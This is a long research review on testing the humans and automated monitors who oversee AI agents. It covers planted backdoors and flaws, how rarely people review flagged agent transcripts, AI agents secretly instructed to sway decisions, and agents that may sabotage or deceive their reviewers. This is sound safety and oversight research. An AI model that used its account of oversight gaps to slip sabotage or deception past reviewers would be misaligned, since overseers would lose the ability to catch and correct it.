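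Raters working without help were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. Raters who saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason, were right on only 20.6%. The unaided raters never saw Sonnet's answer, so the 36.7% measures how often their own answers could have corrected Sonnet's and is not strictly a rate of catching errors.

The loss hardly showed in the raters' overall accuracy, which fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%. Out of 1,000 questions, Sonnet would get about 347 wrong. Unaided raters would be right on 127 of those and aided raters on 71, a drop of 44%. But aided raters would also be right on about 48 more of the 653 questions that Sonnet got right, which would offset most of the loss. A manager who tracked overall accuracy would therefore miss the drop in useful corrections.

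Unaided raters recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, and those who saw Sonnet's suggestions recognised 81.2%. But the aided raters did better on safe plans, so their lower score on unsafe plans looks partly like a shift in criterion, meaning that they had apparently become more willing to approve plans.

A second kind of help had a similar effect. Google's Gemini divided each question into smaller ones and filled in many of the answers for the rater to review. On questions that Gemini got wrong, raters' accuracy was 21.8% with this help and 36.2% without it. In a subset of the data that Shi and colleagues analysed separately, raters with this help also reported higher confidence. Some of the extra confidence may have been justified, since their overall accuracy was two percentage points higher, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that they were better at correcting Gemini.

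A serious weakness of these comparisons is that the groups of raters may have differed in ability. The researchers recruited raters for each condition in separate studies, and their records do not show random assignment.

Their first analysis also shows that a team's score can easily mislead. In one set of factual questions, each question had votes from about seven unaided raters but only about three aided ones, which made unaided people look better than they were. If each rater is independently right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of seven about 71%. A department that counts an error as caught when most of its reviewers flag it could likewise raise its score by adding reviewers to the drill.

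### When AI help raises detection

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with a different kind of tool. They took a research paper describing an AI system's work, inserted claims that misrepresented the code or the logs, and gave eight people up to an hour to find the errors. The four people who had only the paper and the code found an average of 0.25 inserted errors each. The other four could also question an "audit agent", an AI with access to the full record of the research, and found an average of 3.50.

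The groups were tiny, but the gap between them was large. People with the audit agent reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched an inserted error, while the other group reported 21, of which one matched. The unmatched reports may have been false alarms or real flaws that nobody had planted.

Sonnet offered raters an answer to accept, while the audit agent helped people compare a claim with its evidence. Shi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had gathered but not its verdict. That finding fits both results, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to test whether it explains them.

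The inserted errors also suited the audit agent, because each one contradicted a record it could search. If the AI system had used a bad method and described it accurately, the paper and the record would have agreed, and a search for contradictions would have found nothing. Passing a drill with such a tool shows what the engineer and the tool can do together on errors of that kind. The engineer may be much less capable when the tool is unavailable or the record is wrong.

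### Confidence that grows during checking

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) measured people's confidence at several points as they checked an AI's answers. In the larger task, 106 British freelancers each worked through 48 two-choice questions about surgery, law and the invented language Lojban. They estimated the probability of each answer before seeing GPT-4's response, after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

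After doing their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. The same happened in a later group who earned a $15 bonus for nearly every correct answer. Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use. But participants chose the right answer 73% to 74% of the time, no better than if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers.

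Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and a person who verifies several of them may feel that they have verified the conclusion. Suppose someone who looks for supporting evidence finds some 90% of the time when the answer is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. Starting from 75% confidence, finding that evidence justifies this much:

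odds = (0.75 ÷ 0.25) × (0.90 ÷ 0.80) = 3.375, or a probability of about 77%

Someone who finished the search 90% sure would have gained 15 points of confidence from evidence worth two.

Another possibility is that the questions were hard and people researching honestly sometimes reached the wrong answer. Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they too were right 73% of the time. But their results varied widely. Two did better than all 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two did worse than almost everyone. Ten people are too few to show how much of the misplaced confidence came from seeing the AI's answer first.

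In a smaller task, 192 people chatted with an AI about four questions each and were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. That half did better than the rest when the AI was wrong, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis, and their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

An engineer who examines an AI agent's change for 20 minutes and finds nothing wrong could be overconfident, as the freelancers were. Missing a planted backdoor during a normal inspection would be useful evidence that the engineer's confidence was misplaced.

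Asking people to think about their trust in an AI may not be enough. In a Japanese experiment, *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, ten physicians did an exercise meant to match their trust in a diagnostic AI to its accuracy, and ten did not. The exercise group made the right diagnosis 41.5% of the time, compared with 46% for the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The exercise group judged correctly whether to trust the AI in 61.5% of cases.

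Seeing an AI fail can also make people trust it too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of research on clinicians, describes studies in which trust fell sharply after people saw errors, even though the AI was performing as well as expected. An engineer who reacts this way to a planted backdoor could become both too suspicious of the agent and too sure of their ability to catch it.

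### How researchers make planted errors

Litvak planted 100 errors to test AI reviewers. He began with a list of 62 kinds of mistake found in experimental psychology, drawn partly from existing checklists, and then wrote ten errors for each of the ten papers with help from Claude. Some deletions made the test harder. One removed a statistical step that a meta-analysis requires, and another removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main outcome.

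Some deletions were even harder to catch. Litvak removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Without that statement, a reader can't tell whether they might have tried many measures and published only those that worked. None of the AI reviewers asked about it. People may share this weakness, because a reviewer can notice a missing item only by already expecting to see it. The two defects that all 20 of Ma and colleagues' participants missed were also omissions: a result that the write-up never stated and a cleaning step that the code never performed. Two defects are weak evidence, however.

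*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) automated most of the work of planting errors. A language model writes up an experiment from a published machine-learning paper as a proposal. A model then plans one methodological flaw, such as tuning one method more than the method it is compared with, and makes the smallest edit that introduces it. The typical proposal is about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changes 2% of the text.

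Other AI checks then require that the edit differ from what the paper's researchers did and that it change the experiment, not just the wording. A reader must be able to detect the flaw from the proposal alone, and the style must not give it away. The final step removed pairs of original and altered proposals that a panel of AI models found easy, leaving 1,858 pairs.

Ebadian and colleagues then asked people with graduate training in machine learning to check the flaws. Each person compared an original with its altered version, without knowing which was which, and chose the sounder design. They then saw the intended flaw and judged whether it was real and important. They accepted 166 of the 210 flaws. Hard cases were overrepresented in the sample, and after correcting for this, the researchers estimate that 86% of the full set is valid.

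Reviewers accepted as real 93% of the planted flaws that at least two of three leading AI models had detected, but only 66% of those that all three had missed. The usual objection was that the edit changed the experiment without clearly making it worse.

An organiser who picks the errors that AI models find hardest will therefore also pick many that are not really errors. If a third of the items are disputed, a reviewer who catches every genuine flaw and approves the rest will score only 66%. They will also be told they missed flaws when their judgement was reasonable, which could leave them less confident than they should be. Having people check the items first would prevent much of this, but it takes expert time. Even in *Tampered ML*, only one person reviewed each item, and Litvak only spot-checked his errors.

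### Why planted errors may differ from real ones

An organiser usually plants an error by changing one part of a sound piece of work, so the altered part may conflict with the rest. A real mistake can affect everything the AI does afterwards. In the flawed models submitted by Ma and colleagues' participants, for example, the invented rule, the predictions and the accuracy score were all consistent with one another. The score was suspiciously high, but a reviewer looking for an inconsistency might not have found one.

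Real proposals may also have several weaknesses that interact, and reviewers seldom have a sound version for comparison. When Ebadian and colleagues asked AI models to score each proposal separately, every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse than when it saw the original and altered versions together. People might show a similar drop, but nobody tested them this way.

Being told that there is a flaw to find may also help. On a harder subset of the pairs, two leading AI models did better when told that one design contained a flaw than when asked which design was sounder. Human reviewers get the same hint from an announced drill but not from ordinary work.

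How well people catch errors also depends on how well they know the subject. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment with more optimistic results, in which people working with an AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. They concluded that participants probably did well partly because they relied on their own knowledge when they had it and deferred to the AI when they did not. Similarly, an engineer may catch every planted error in a familiar part of the code, but that success would not carry over to code that only the AI agent understands.

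Using an AI's own mistakes avoids some of these problems but brings others. Researchers can collect only mistakes that someone has already recognised, so the most deceptive ones may be missing. Shi and colleagues also rejected tasks that AI models did too well on, including finding backdoors in code, where their screening model scored 95.8%. As a result, the AI models in their study were wrong far more often than an engineer would expect from a good coding agent.

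Ebadian and colleagues warn that high scores on their test could create a false sense of security about AI reviewers. The same could happen with people who score well on planted errors, but none of these experiments tested that.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have measured AI overseers' confidence in their own checking before and after they passed a drill. Recchia and colleagues measured confidence in an AI's answers, and Ma and colleagues measured confidence in finished work. The closest evidence comes from experiments by Katyal and colleagues, in which selective feedback changed how well people thought they were doing at simple visual tasks.

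Researchers could fill the gap by randomly dividing engineers who review AI-written code into three groups. One group would review changes containing easy planted backdoors, another would review changes containing hard ones, and both would learn their scores. A control group would review a similar number of changes with nothing planted in them. Random assignment matters because people who pass a given drill are probably better reviewers than those who fail it. Assigning the easy and hard drills at random would make passing depend largely on chance.

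Before and after the drill, the engineers would estimate how many backdoors they would catch if 100 of the changes they reviewed contained one. A separate question would ask how often they expect the AI agent to produce a faulty change, so that the researchers could distinguish trust in the AI from confidence in checking. Everyone would then review ordinary changes containing a few real AI errors that experts had already confirmed. The researchers would record catches and false alarms, and compare the groups:

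overconfidence = predicted catch rate − actual catch rate

effect of the drill = overconfidence in the drill group − overconfidence in the control group

Suppose the control group expects to catch 60% of errors but catches 50%, while the easy-drill group expects to catch 80% but catches 58%. Overconfidence is 10 percentage points in the control group and 22 in the easy-drill group, so the drill has added 12 points. It has also improved detection by 8 points, so a manager might sensibly keep the drill and work on the overconfidence separately.

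The experiment would be large but feasible. To have a good chance of detecting a 10-point effect, researchers need roughly this many people in each group:

people per group ≈ 16 × variance ÷ 10²

Suppose people's true overconfidence varies with a standard deviation of 20 points and they catch about half of the errors. The variance of measured overconfidence is then about 400 + 2,500 ÷ (errors per person). Each group needs about 84 people if each person sees 20 real errors, or about 144 if each sees five. If 1% of changes are faulty, each person must review 2,000 changes to see 20 errors, but only 500 to see five. Recruiting more people and giving each one fewer errors would cut total reviewing by more than half.

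Testing managers' confidence in their engineers would be much cheaper. Researchers could show managers a report that their engineers caught 19 of 20 planted backdoors, then ask what share of real ones they expect the engineers to catch and how much more code they would let the AI agent submit. A randomly chosen half of the managers would also learn how easy the planted backdoors were to spot and how many good code changes the engineers had rejected. If these managers' estimates were no lower than the others', a fuller report would not be enough to prevent overconfidence.

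## Proposals to test the human reviewers of AI agents

Nobody has tested whether passing drills makes reviewers overconfident, but researchers already propose using drills as evidence that human review of AI agents works. The drills would measure how much reviewers catch, but none of the proposals asks reviewers or managers to predict the score beforehand. The results could therefore show that reviewers miss a lot without showing whether anyone had expected them to do better.

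### Flaws that get past both monitors and people

Pistillo and colleagues use the word "handoff" for AI companies delegating research to AI agents, including the job of reviewing and approving other agents' work. They want policymakers to set a standard for what companies disclose about it. Among other measures, they propose a staged drill in which testers plant flaws, such as a backdoored code change, across all of a company's agent activity. The company would then report the share of these flaws that neither automated monitors nor people identified.

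They estimate that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity. At OpenAI, between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 internal coding sessions reached a reviewer. The share at Anthropic appears to be lower. Its monitors flag one or two transcripts per thousand, so the 100,000 weekly flags mentioned earlier imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read about 50, or at most one in a million. These figures cover dedicated safety review, not engineers who look at an agent's code during their own work.

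Apollo Research has planted failures in records of agents' work to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. As of November 2026, according to Pistillo and colleagues, no company had run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not evaluate its human review step extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Even a published test would probably overstate how well reviewers detect real failures. Pistillo and colleagues cite the American airport audits as evidence of this risk.

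The proposed figure combines the work of monitors and people, so it measures neither well. Suppose testers plant 1,000 flaws. The monitors flag 900, an automated filter discards 300 of those flags, and reviewers recognise 480 of the 600 that reach them. The company has caught 48% of the flaws, although its reviewers caught 80% of those they saw. If engineers then stop the filter from discarding flags, and reviewers still recognise 80%, they will catch 720 flaws and the company's rate will rise to 72%. A company would need to report each stage separately to show how well its reviewers perform.

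Pistillo and colleagues focus on people because people are the last line of defence when monitors fail. But a safety reviewer who sees one transcript in a million, chosen from those the monitors flagged, has almost no chance of finding a flaw the monitors missed. To learn whether people could find such flaws, testers would have to send some transcripts containing them straight to reviewers.

Pistillo and colleagues would also measure how long people take to review a flagged problem and fix it. In one incident disclosed by OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the agent. This would have passed as a quick success in a drill that ended when the reviewer recognised the problem. Delays could also grow in a crisis. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people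 kept reading 50 a week, reading them all would take almost two years, though Pistillo and colleagues expect that reviewers could speed up in an emergency.

### Flawed proposals that people should reject

Another of their measures concerns large decisions, such as whether to start a costly training run or deploy a model. Companies would list the decisions they reserve for people. Testers would then plant flawed proposals from AI agents and measure the share that people override. A low share would suggest that the people in charge were approving whatever the agents recommended.

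There is some reason to worry that AI agents can sway people's choices. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which the agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show how often they would have chosen it anyway.

The proposal includes an override rate but no false-alarm rate. It needs both, because otherwise a manager who rejected nearly everything would get a high score.

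It may also be hard to agree on which proposals are flawed. A backdoor is clearly a flaw, but experts can disagree about whether a training run is worth its cost. Even when the planted flaws were fairly specific, as in machine-learning experiments, Ebadian and colleagues' reviewers rejected 44 of 210 as not real or not important. A company also makes few decisions of this size, so a planted proposal would be hard to disguise and each result would have a large effect on the score.

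### Planted errors as a sign of fatigue

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents gradually wears down the attention and skill the job requires. They suggest that employers plant known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output. A reviewer who missed one would take a break, rotate to other work or go for retraining.

This use carries less risk of overconfidence, because the employer acts on the misses and doesn't treat the catches as proof of ability. But a single miss is weak evidence of fatigue. If a reviewer catches 80% of canaries when fully alert and gets one canary per working day, the employer would send that reviewer on an unnecessary break about once a week. A drop below the reviewer's usual catch rate would be better evidence of fatigue.

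Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking how often reviewers disagree with the agent. A decline might mean that reviewers have stopped thinking critically, or that the agent has improved. Canaries can help show which, because the employer controls their number and difficulty. If reviewers override the agent less often but still catch as many canaries, the agent has probably improved. Their position paper reports no trial of canaries with people who oversee AI agents.

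### Testing people without their automated checker

Reviewers who do well with an automated checker may do badly when it fails. Gan and Gan propose a way to measure both abilities. An organisation first names the kind of error that reviewers must catch. It then gives them new cases, some faulty and some sound, once with the checker and once without, and records the errors they catch and their false alarms. It also scores the checker alone on the same cases and repeats the test over time.

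The analysis uses d', the measure of how well someone tells faulty items from sound ones. In Gan and Gan's model, people and the checker provide independent evidence, so the squares of their d' values add up:

d'² (people with checker) = d'² (people alone) + d'² (checker alone)

The worked example is simulated and involves no real reviewers. With false alarms held at 5%, the simulated reviewers detect 50.0% of errors without the checker and 91.1% with it. Their sensitivity (d') is 1.645 alone and 2.993 with the checker. The squares of these values are 2.71 and 8.96, and the difference, 6.25, is the checker's contribution. By the same formula, the checker alone would detect about 80% of errors.

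A reviewer in this example who took 91% as a measure of their own skill would be overconfident by 41 percentage points if the checker failed. Ordinary drills would not correct this mistake, because reviewers normally take them with their usual tools switched on.

Scoring the checker separately can also show whether people use it well. If the same reviewers reached a d'² of only 7 with the checker, they would detect about 84% of errors and lose nearly a third of what it could add. They might be accepting its verdicts too readily, or they and the checker might be relying on the same evidence. The comparison works best when the checker gives a graded score, because a pass-or-fail verdict leaves out some of the checker's information.

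Gan and Gan also use the model to show how a better checker could leave people less prepared. They assume that an organisation pays for training and practice only as far as these reduce its total costs. As the checker improves, human skill prevents fewer errors in ordinary work, so the organisation lets that skill decline.

| Checker in the model | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails |
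|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% |

An AI company could see the same pattern in the combined measure that Pistillo and colleagues propose. As its monitors improved, it could report fewer missed flaws every year while its reviewers became worse at working without the monitors.

The model's numbers are hypothetical, but doctors may have experienced something similar. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can become cancer. After clinics introduced AI assistance, the share of procedures without it that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors may have lost skill, but a change in their effort or in the mix of patients could also explain the drop.

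Repeating the test matters because a pass shows what reviewers can do now, not what they will be able to do months into an outage. If they lose 10% of their trained ability each period and new training takes four periods to help, they would need to start about 37% above the required level to stay above it until help arrived (1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.37). The decline is hard to measure because, in the worked case, reviewers who stopped practising would lose about 0.37 from their d'² in one period, while a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound items has a standard error of about 0.8.

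Gan and Gan suggest testing reviewers of AI-written research by planting mistakes, such as a sign error or an unsuitable statistical test, in analyses that people have already verified. Their warning that planted errors test only the planted types applies here too, so a good score would show only that reviewers can find those kinds of mistakes. The framework also does not model an AI system that chooses which errors to make, so it offers limited reassurance about an agent that is trying to deceive its reviewers.

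### Defects that people find after review

Companies could avoid the problem of unrealistic planted errors by tracking real ones. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies randomly sample AI-generated work, such as code changes and analyses of experiments. For each item, the company would record whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, and what defects anyone found. For each defect, it would record how serious it was and whether it was found during review, before the work went into use, or afterwards.

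Recording how often reviewers catch agents' real errors gives direct evidence about those errors, including kinds that no security team thought to plant. But nobody can count the errors that remain hidden, so the recorded catch rate will usually be too high.

Recent work will also tend to look better than it is, because its defects have had less time to surface. A company that compares last week's code with last year's may see an improvement for this reason alone. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how long defects took to surface, which would help readers allow for the delay. They also warn that existing checks may be better at finding human mistakes than AI ones, and that companies may disagree about what counts as a defect, especially in a scientific paper.

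Results from planted errors and real defects can therefore correct each other. If reviewers catch 95% of planted errors but only 60% of the real defects that eventually surface, the planted errors are probably too easy. Counting the defects that never surfaced would widen the gap, because reviewers missed all of those. But companies may be reluctant to publish both numbers. Chan and colleagues also propose controlled tests of whether reviewers and monitors catch sabotage, and expect that companies with strong results might share them selectively. They rate defect records as more sensitive because those could reveal that oversight is failing, so outsiders may see mostly the favorable test results.

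### The duties in the EU's AI Act

European law could give companies another reason to run drills. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

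Neither duty applies yet, because lawmakers postponed the start date for that part of the Act in July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The rules will now apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), and to other high-risk systems from 2028. The listed uses include hiring and credit scoring, so the rules would probably not cover an agent that writes code inside an AI company.

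The two articles set no minimum detection rate. Gan and Gan point out that the Act also does not specify how overseers should keep their competence once AI does the routine work. A company might try to meet the duty about automation bias with a briefing, but the Berlin experiments showed that a warning can have little effect.

Langer and colleagues describe a more demanding test, in which overseers monitor a system for a set time while testers record whether the overseers notice bad outputs and override them correctly. They also warn that without concrete standards, companies could present almost any oversight arrangement as compliant. A drill score would look more convincing than a completed checklist, which is a reason to ask how the company obtained the score.

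### When the pass rate becomes a target

Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring of reviewers is subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to raise it. A company that publishes its pass rate, or needs a certain rate before it can release a model, could raise the rate by planting errors similar to last month's or by rewarding reviewers for rejecting anything odd. Even without cheating, a manager choosing between two reasonable sets of planted errors might prefer the one that the team is more likely to pass. Such figures can mislead for years, as happened at American airports, where official pass rates were too high.

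Allowing repeated attempts can weaken the evidence from a pass as much as using easy errors. Suppose a regulator requires reviewers to catch at least 18 of 20 planted flaws. A team that catches 95% of flaws has a 92% chance of passing on a single attempt, and a team that catches 80% has a 21% chance, so the better team is about 4.5 times as likely to pass. If both teams may try up to three times, the better one is almost certain to pass and the weaker one has a 50% chance, so the better team is only twice as likely to pass. The public would need to know how many attempts the company made to interpret a pass.

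Even an accurate detection rate can make oversight seem safer than it is. Reviewers who catch 90% of sabotage attempts have only a 35% chance of catching ten independent attempts in a row (0.9¹⁰). Gan and Gan note that tests of safeguards against sabotage count any attack that gets through, so the required detection rate is very high. In their illustration, reviewers who detect 50% of errors without the checker would need more than six times as much trained ability to detect 99% at the same false-alarm rate. To meet such a standard, a company would probably also need other protections, such as delaying a decision or using another independent checker.

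Publicity may also harm individual reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues point out that employers could use canary results to judge staff performance. Reviewers who feared for their jobs would have good reason to flag more work, including sound work, which would raise the catch rate and slow everyone down. Gaube and colleagues describe a related danger, that overseers become scapegoats for failures that designers or managers caused. A record of passed drills could make scapegoating easier, because a company could argue that the reviewer had shown they could catch such errors.

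The case for disclosure is still strong. Pistillo and colleagues complain that companies now report on handoff voluntarily, sporadically and each by its own measures, so governments know little about whether human review works. Bad scores would be especially useful, because reviewers who miss half of a set of fairly obvious backdoors are unlikely to do better with subtle ones. A perfect score on the same set would not show whether reviewers can catch subtle backdoors. A regulator could therefore treat a failed drill as grounds to delay a release without treating a passed drill as enough to allow it.

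That would reduce the harm from a misleading pass, but the company would still want to pass. Mitchell and colleagues advise against letting anyone who benefits from an approval oversee the work, and the same reasoning applies to whoever plants the errors and marks the results. Pistillo and colleagues want independent or government assessors to examine what companies report. Access could be an obstacle. Pistillo and colleagues describe an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic as the most extensive independent one so far, and its public version left out most of the decisive evidence.

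## How to design a drill that calibrates confidence

No published study appears to have compared drill designs by their effect on overseers' confidence, so designers have to combine research on what people detect with separate research on how well they judge their own accuracy. A drill's purposes also conflict, particularly over how often to plant errors.

### Open or blind

In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms from 50 cancer cases and 50 healthy ones into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a large academic hospital over nine months. Nine months after that, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a three-hour session that they knew was a study. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work but only 12% in the session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work were found by all six readers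 in the session.

The readers wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases in ordinary work and 27% in the study session. These figures give a criterion (c) of about 0.16 in ordinary work and −0.28 in the session, so the readers apparently needed less evidence to flag a case when they knew it was a study. Their d' was also higher in the session, at about 1.8 compared with 1.4, but with so few cases that difference could be chance.

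Besides being open, the session had cancer in half of its cases, compared with about 1% in the clinic, and Evans and colleagues think this difference was the main reason for the gap. The study is good evidence against trusting scores from open tests packed with errors, but it can't show how much reviewers improve just because they know about a test. The case for measuring reviewers with blind cases and teaching them with open ones is therefore partly an inference, though laboratories that use both have found that they work well for these purposes.

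Blind drills can also give lopsided feedback. The radiologists learned that a case was planted only if they tried to report something abnormal. This kept them from following up on patients who didn't exist, but those who missed a planted cancer got no feedback. A security team that copied this arrangement would tell engineers about every attack they caught and none that they missed. Katyal and colleagues found that mostly positive feedback raises people's opinion of their own performance, so the team should reveal the misses too, even if it waits until the end of the week.

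### How often to plant errors

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 extra displays with feedback, whether scattered among the ordinary ones or grouped in one block. A later experiment suggested that the extra displays helped by making targets seem more common, and not through feedback alone.

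If planted errors work the same way on reviewers, they keep people alert by making them overestimate how often errors occur. Suppose Ana, the code reviewer in the earlier example, works in a department that receives 2,500 changes a week, two or three of them faulty. The security team plants faults in 50 others, raising the faulty share to about 2%. On the earlier assumptions, if Ana adjusted fully to the new rate, she would catch about 92% of faults instead of 49%, but she would also reject about 24% of sound changes instead of under 2%.

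Real reviewers probably adjust much less than this, and the students' false alarms stayed below about 2%. Still, a pass rate from a drill month shows only how reviewers perform while drills are running. An organisation that plants errors continuously avoids this problem because its reviewers are equally alert when they meet real faults, but it may have more false alarms.

Making planted errors as rare as real ones would give a more representative score. But at two or three a week, planting 236 would take almost two years, and the company might replace its AI agent several times in that period. A workable compromise is to plant many errors for a few weeks, then a handful each week for the rest of the year, and compare the catch rates. Nobody appears to have tested this schedule on people who review AI output.

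### Which errors, and how hard

In their second experiment, Becker and colleagues had 160 students look for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, students became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Even when only a fifth of the planted targets were of one kind, students found slightly more of that kind. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the target planted most often, and did not search the displays more thoroughly.

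Planted errors don't have to match real ones exactly. Becker and colleagues describe earlier research in which planted guns and knives helped people searching baggage images, even though the real targets were different guns and knives. Reviewing code takes more reasoning than finding a letter, so engineers might generalise better than the students did. But there was also little transfer between kinds of failure in the Berlin experiments with a simulated life-support system, so it seems safer to plant a few errors of many kinds than many errors of one kind.

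Some of the inserted errors should be omissions, such as a missing permission check, because omissions were the only errors that all of Litvak's AI reviewers missed. If that pattern holds for code, automated reviewers could catch many of the other inserted errors, and people would be most useful for noticing what is absent. Litvak did not measure how many sound passages the AI reviewers wrongly flagged.

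How overconfident people appear in a drill depends partly on how difficult the errors are. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked which of two periods each came from. Before any training, the students' confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 18 percentage points on hard slides but only about 4 on easy ones. A drill with only easy errors could make reviewers look well calibrated even if they would be badly overconfident about subtle flaws. Including errors of varied difficulty and reporting results separately for each level would reveal this.

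### Scoring confidence as well as catches

To measure calibration, reviewers have to say how sure they are. For each change, an engineer can write down the probability that it is faulty before learning the answer. The usual way to score these probabilities is the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of changes, f is the stated probability that a change is faulty, and o is 1 if it is faulty and 0 if it is sound. Lower scores are better. If an engineer states a 90% probability that a change is faulty, that adds 0.01 to the sum if the change is faulty and 0.81 if it is sound.

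Suppose the engineer reviews 100 changes, half of them faulty. They give 50 changes a 90% chance of being faulty, and 35 of these are. They give the other 50 a 10% chance, and 15 of these are faulty. Their stated probability is off by 0.1 for 70 changes and by 0.9 for 30:

(70 × 0.1² + 30 × 0.9²) ÷ 100 = 0.25

Someone who wrote 50% for every change without reading any would get the same score. Yet the engineer can somewhat distinguish faulty changes from sound ones, because 70% of the changes they suspected were faulty, compared with 30% of the others. If they had written 70% and 30% instead, their score would have improved to 0.21, although they would have caught no more faults.

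Researchers therefore split the score into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + P(faulty) × P(sound)

The calibration error is the same as the calibration score in the phishing research. Resolution measures how well the stated probabilities separate faulty changes from sound ones. The engineer's score of 0.25 is 0.04 − 0.04 + 0.25. If the engineer writes 70% and 30% instead, the calibration error disappears but resolution stays at 0.04. A security team should report the two parts separately, because only higher resolution means that reviewers have become better at telling faulty changes from sound ones.

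When faults are rare, even engineers who read nothing can get a good Brier score, just as they can get high average accuracy. The score is more informative on a set with many known faults, where the team can compare reviewers on the same cases.

Engineers should also forecast their own catch rate before and after the drill, because the Brier score doesn't measure what they believe about their ability. This follows the experiment proposed earlier, but with a separate forecast for each type of error, including types outside the drill. If an engineer catches every backdoor and then raises their forecast for an unrelated kind of flaw, the drill has probably given them unjustified confidence. Managers should make the same forecasts.

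One engineer's results will be noisy. Someone who forecasts 90% and then catches 9 of 12 errors looks overconfident by 15 points, but a person whose true rate is 90% would catch nine or fewer about 11% of the time. The average gap between forecast and result across a department is much more reliable.

Reviewers should also write down their probability estimates before they see an automated monitor's assessment. Otherwise, a good score might mainly reflect the monitor's accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of commitment to keep people from anchoring on the AI's recommendation, and it also gives the organisation a record to study later.

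### Whether feedback improves calibration

In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's classic study, *Training for calibration* (1980), people completed 11 sessions of 200 questions each. After every session, each person received a graph comparing their confidence with their accuracy and discussed it with a researcher for five to ten minutes. Calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the gain came after the first round of feedback. A three-session version had a similar result.

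The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suggested that people had learned to make simple adjustments to the probabilities they stated. If someone has merely learned to write 75% where they used to write 90%, the lesson will help only on tasks where they were overconfident.

Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts on questions about city populations before and after a commercial course lasting three to four hours. Averaged over two kinds of question, the analysts' overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1. But the average hid the fact that they had been overconfident only when estimating a range. They had started out underconfident on true-or-false statements, and the course made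 them more so.

The analysts' gains on the two kinds of question were also unrelated, which suggests that the course made them less confident in general rather than better at judging when to be confident. The study had no untrained group for comparison. Even so, a security team should find out whether its reviewers are overconfident or underconfident before telling them to be less sure, and should test them on the kind of judgment they make at work.

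Teaching people about a subject can make them more overconfident. In Stone and Opel's experiment, students who heard a half-hour lecture on art history improved their accuracy on easy slides from 74% to 81%, but their average confidence rose from about 78% to 92%. Another group instead received a few minutes of personal feedback on their calibration, and their overconfidence on hard slides fell from 19 points to 11, with no clear gain in accuracy. A drill that explains what backdoors look like resembles the lecture, so it should probably include feedback on confidence as well, though no group in the experiment received both.

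Automated feedback has a weaker record. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) ran two experiments with 610 and 871 people and found no benefit from telling participants whether each answer was right, or from adding a confidence score and a summary of their over- or underconfidence. In the successful programmes, an experienced person usually explained the results, which may be why they worked. Workplace Insight's *Accurate feedback doesn’t necessarily dent people’s overconfidence* reports on research in which overconfidence persisted among 3,388 competitive chess players despite the constant feedback they get from their ratings.

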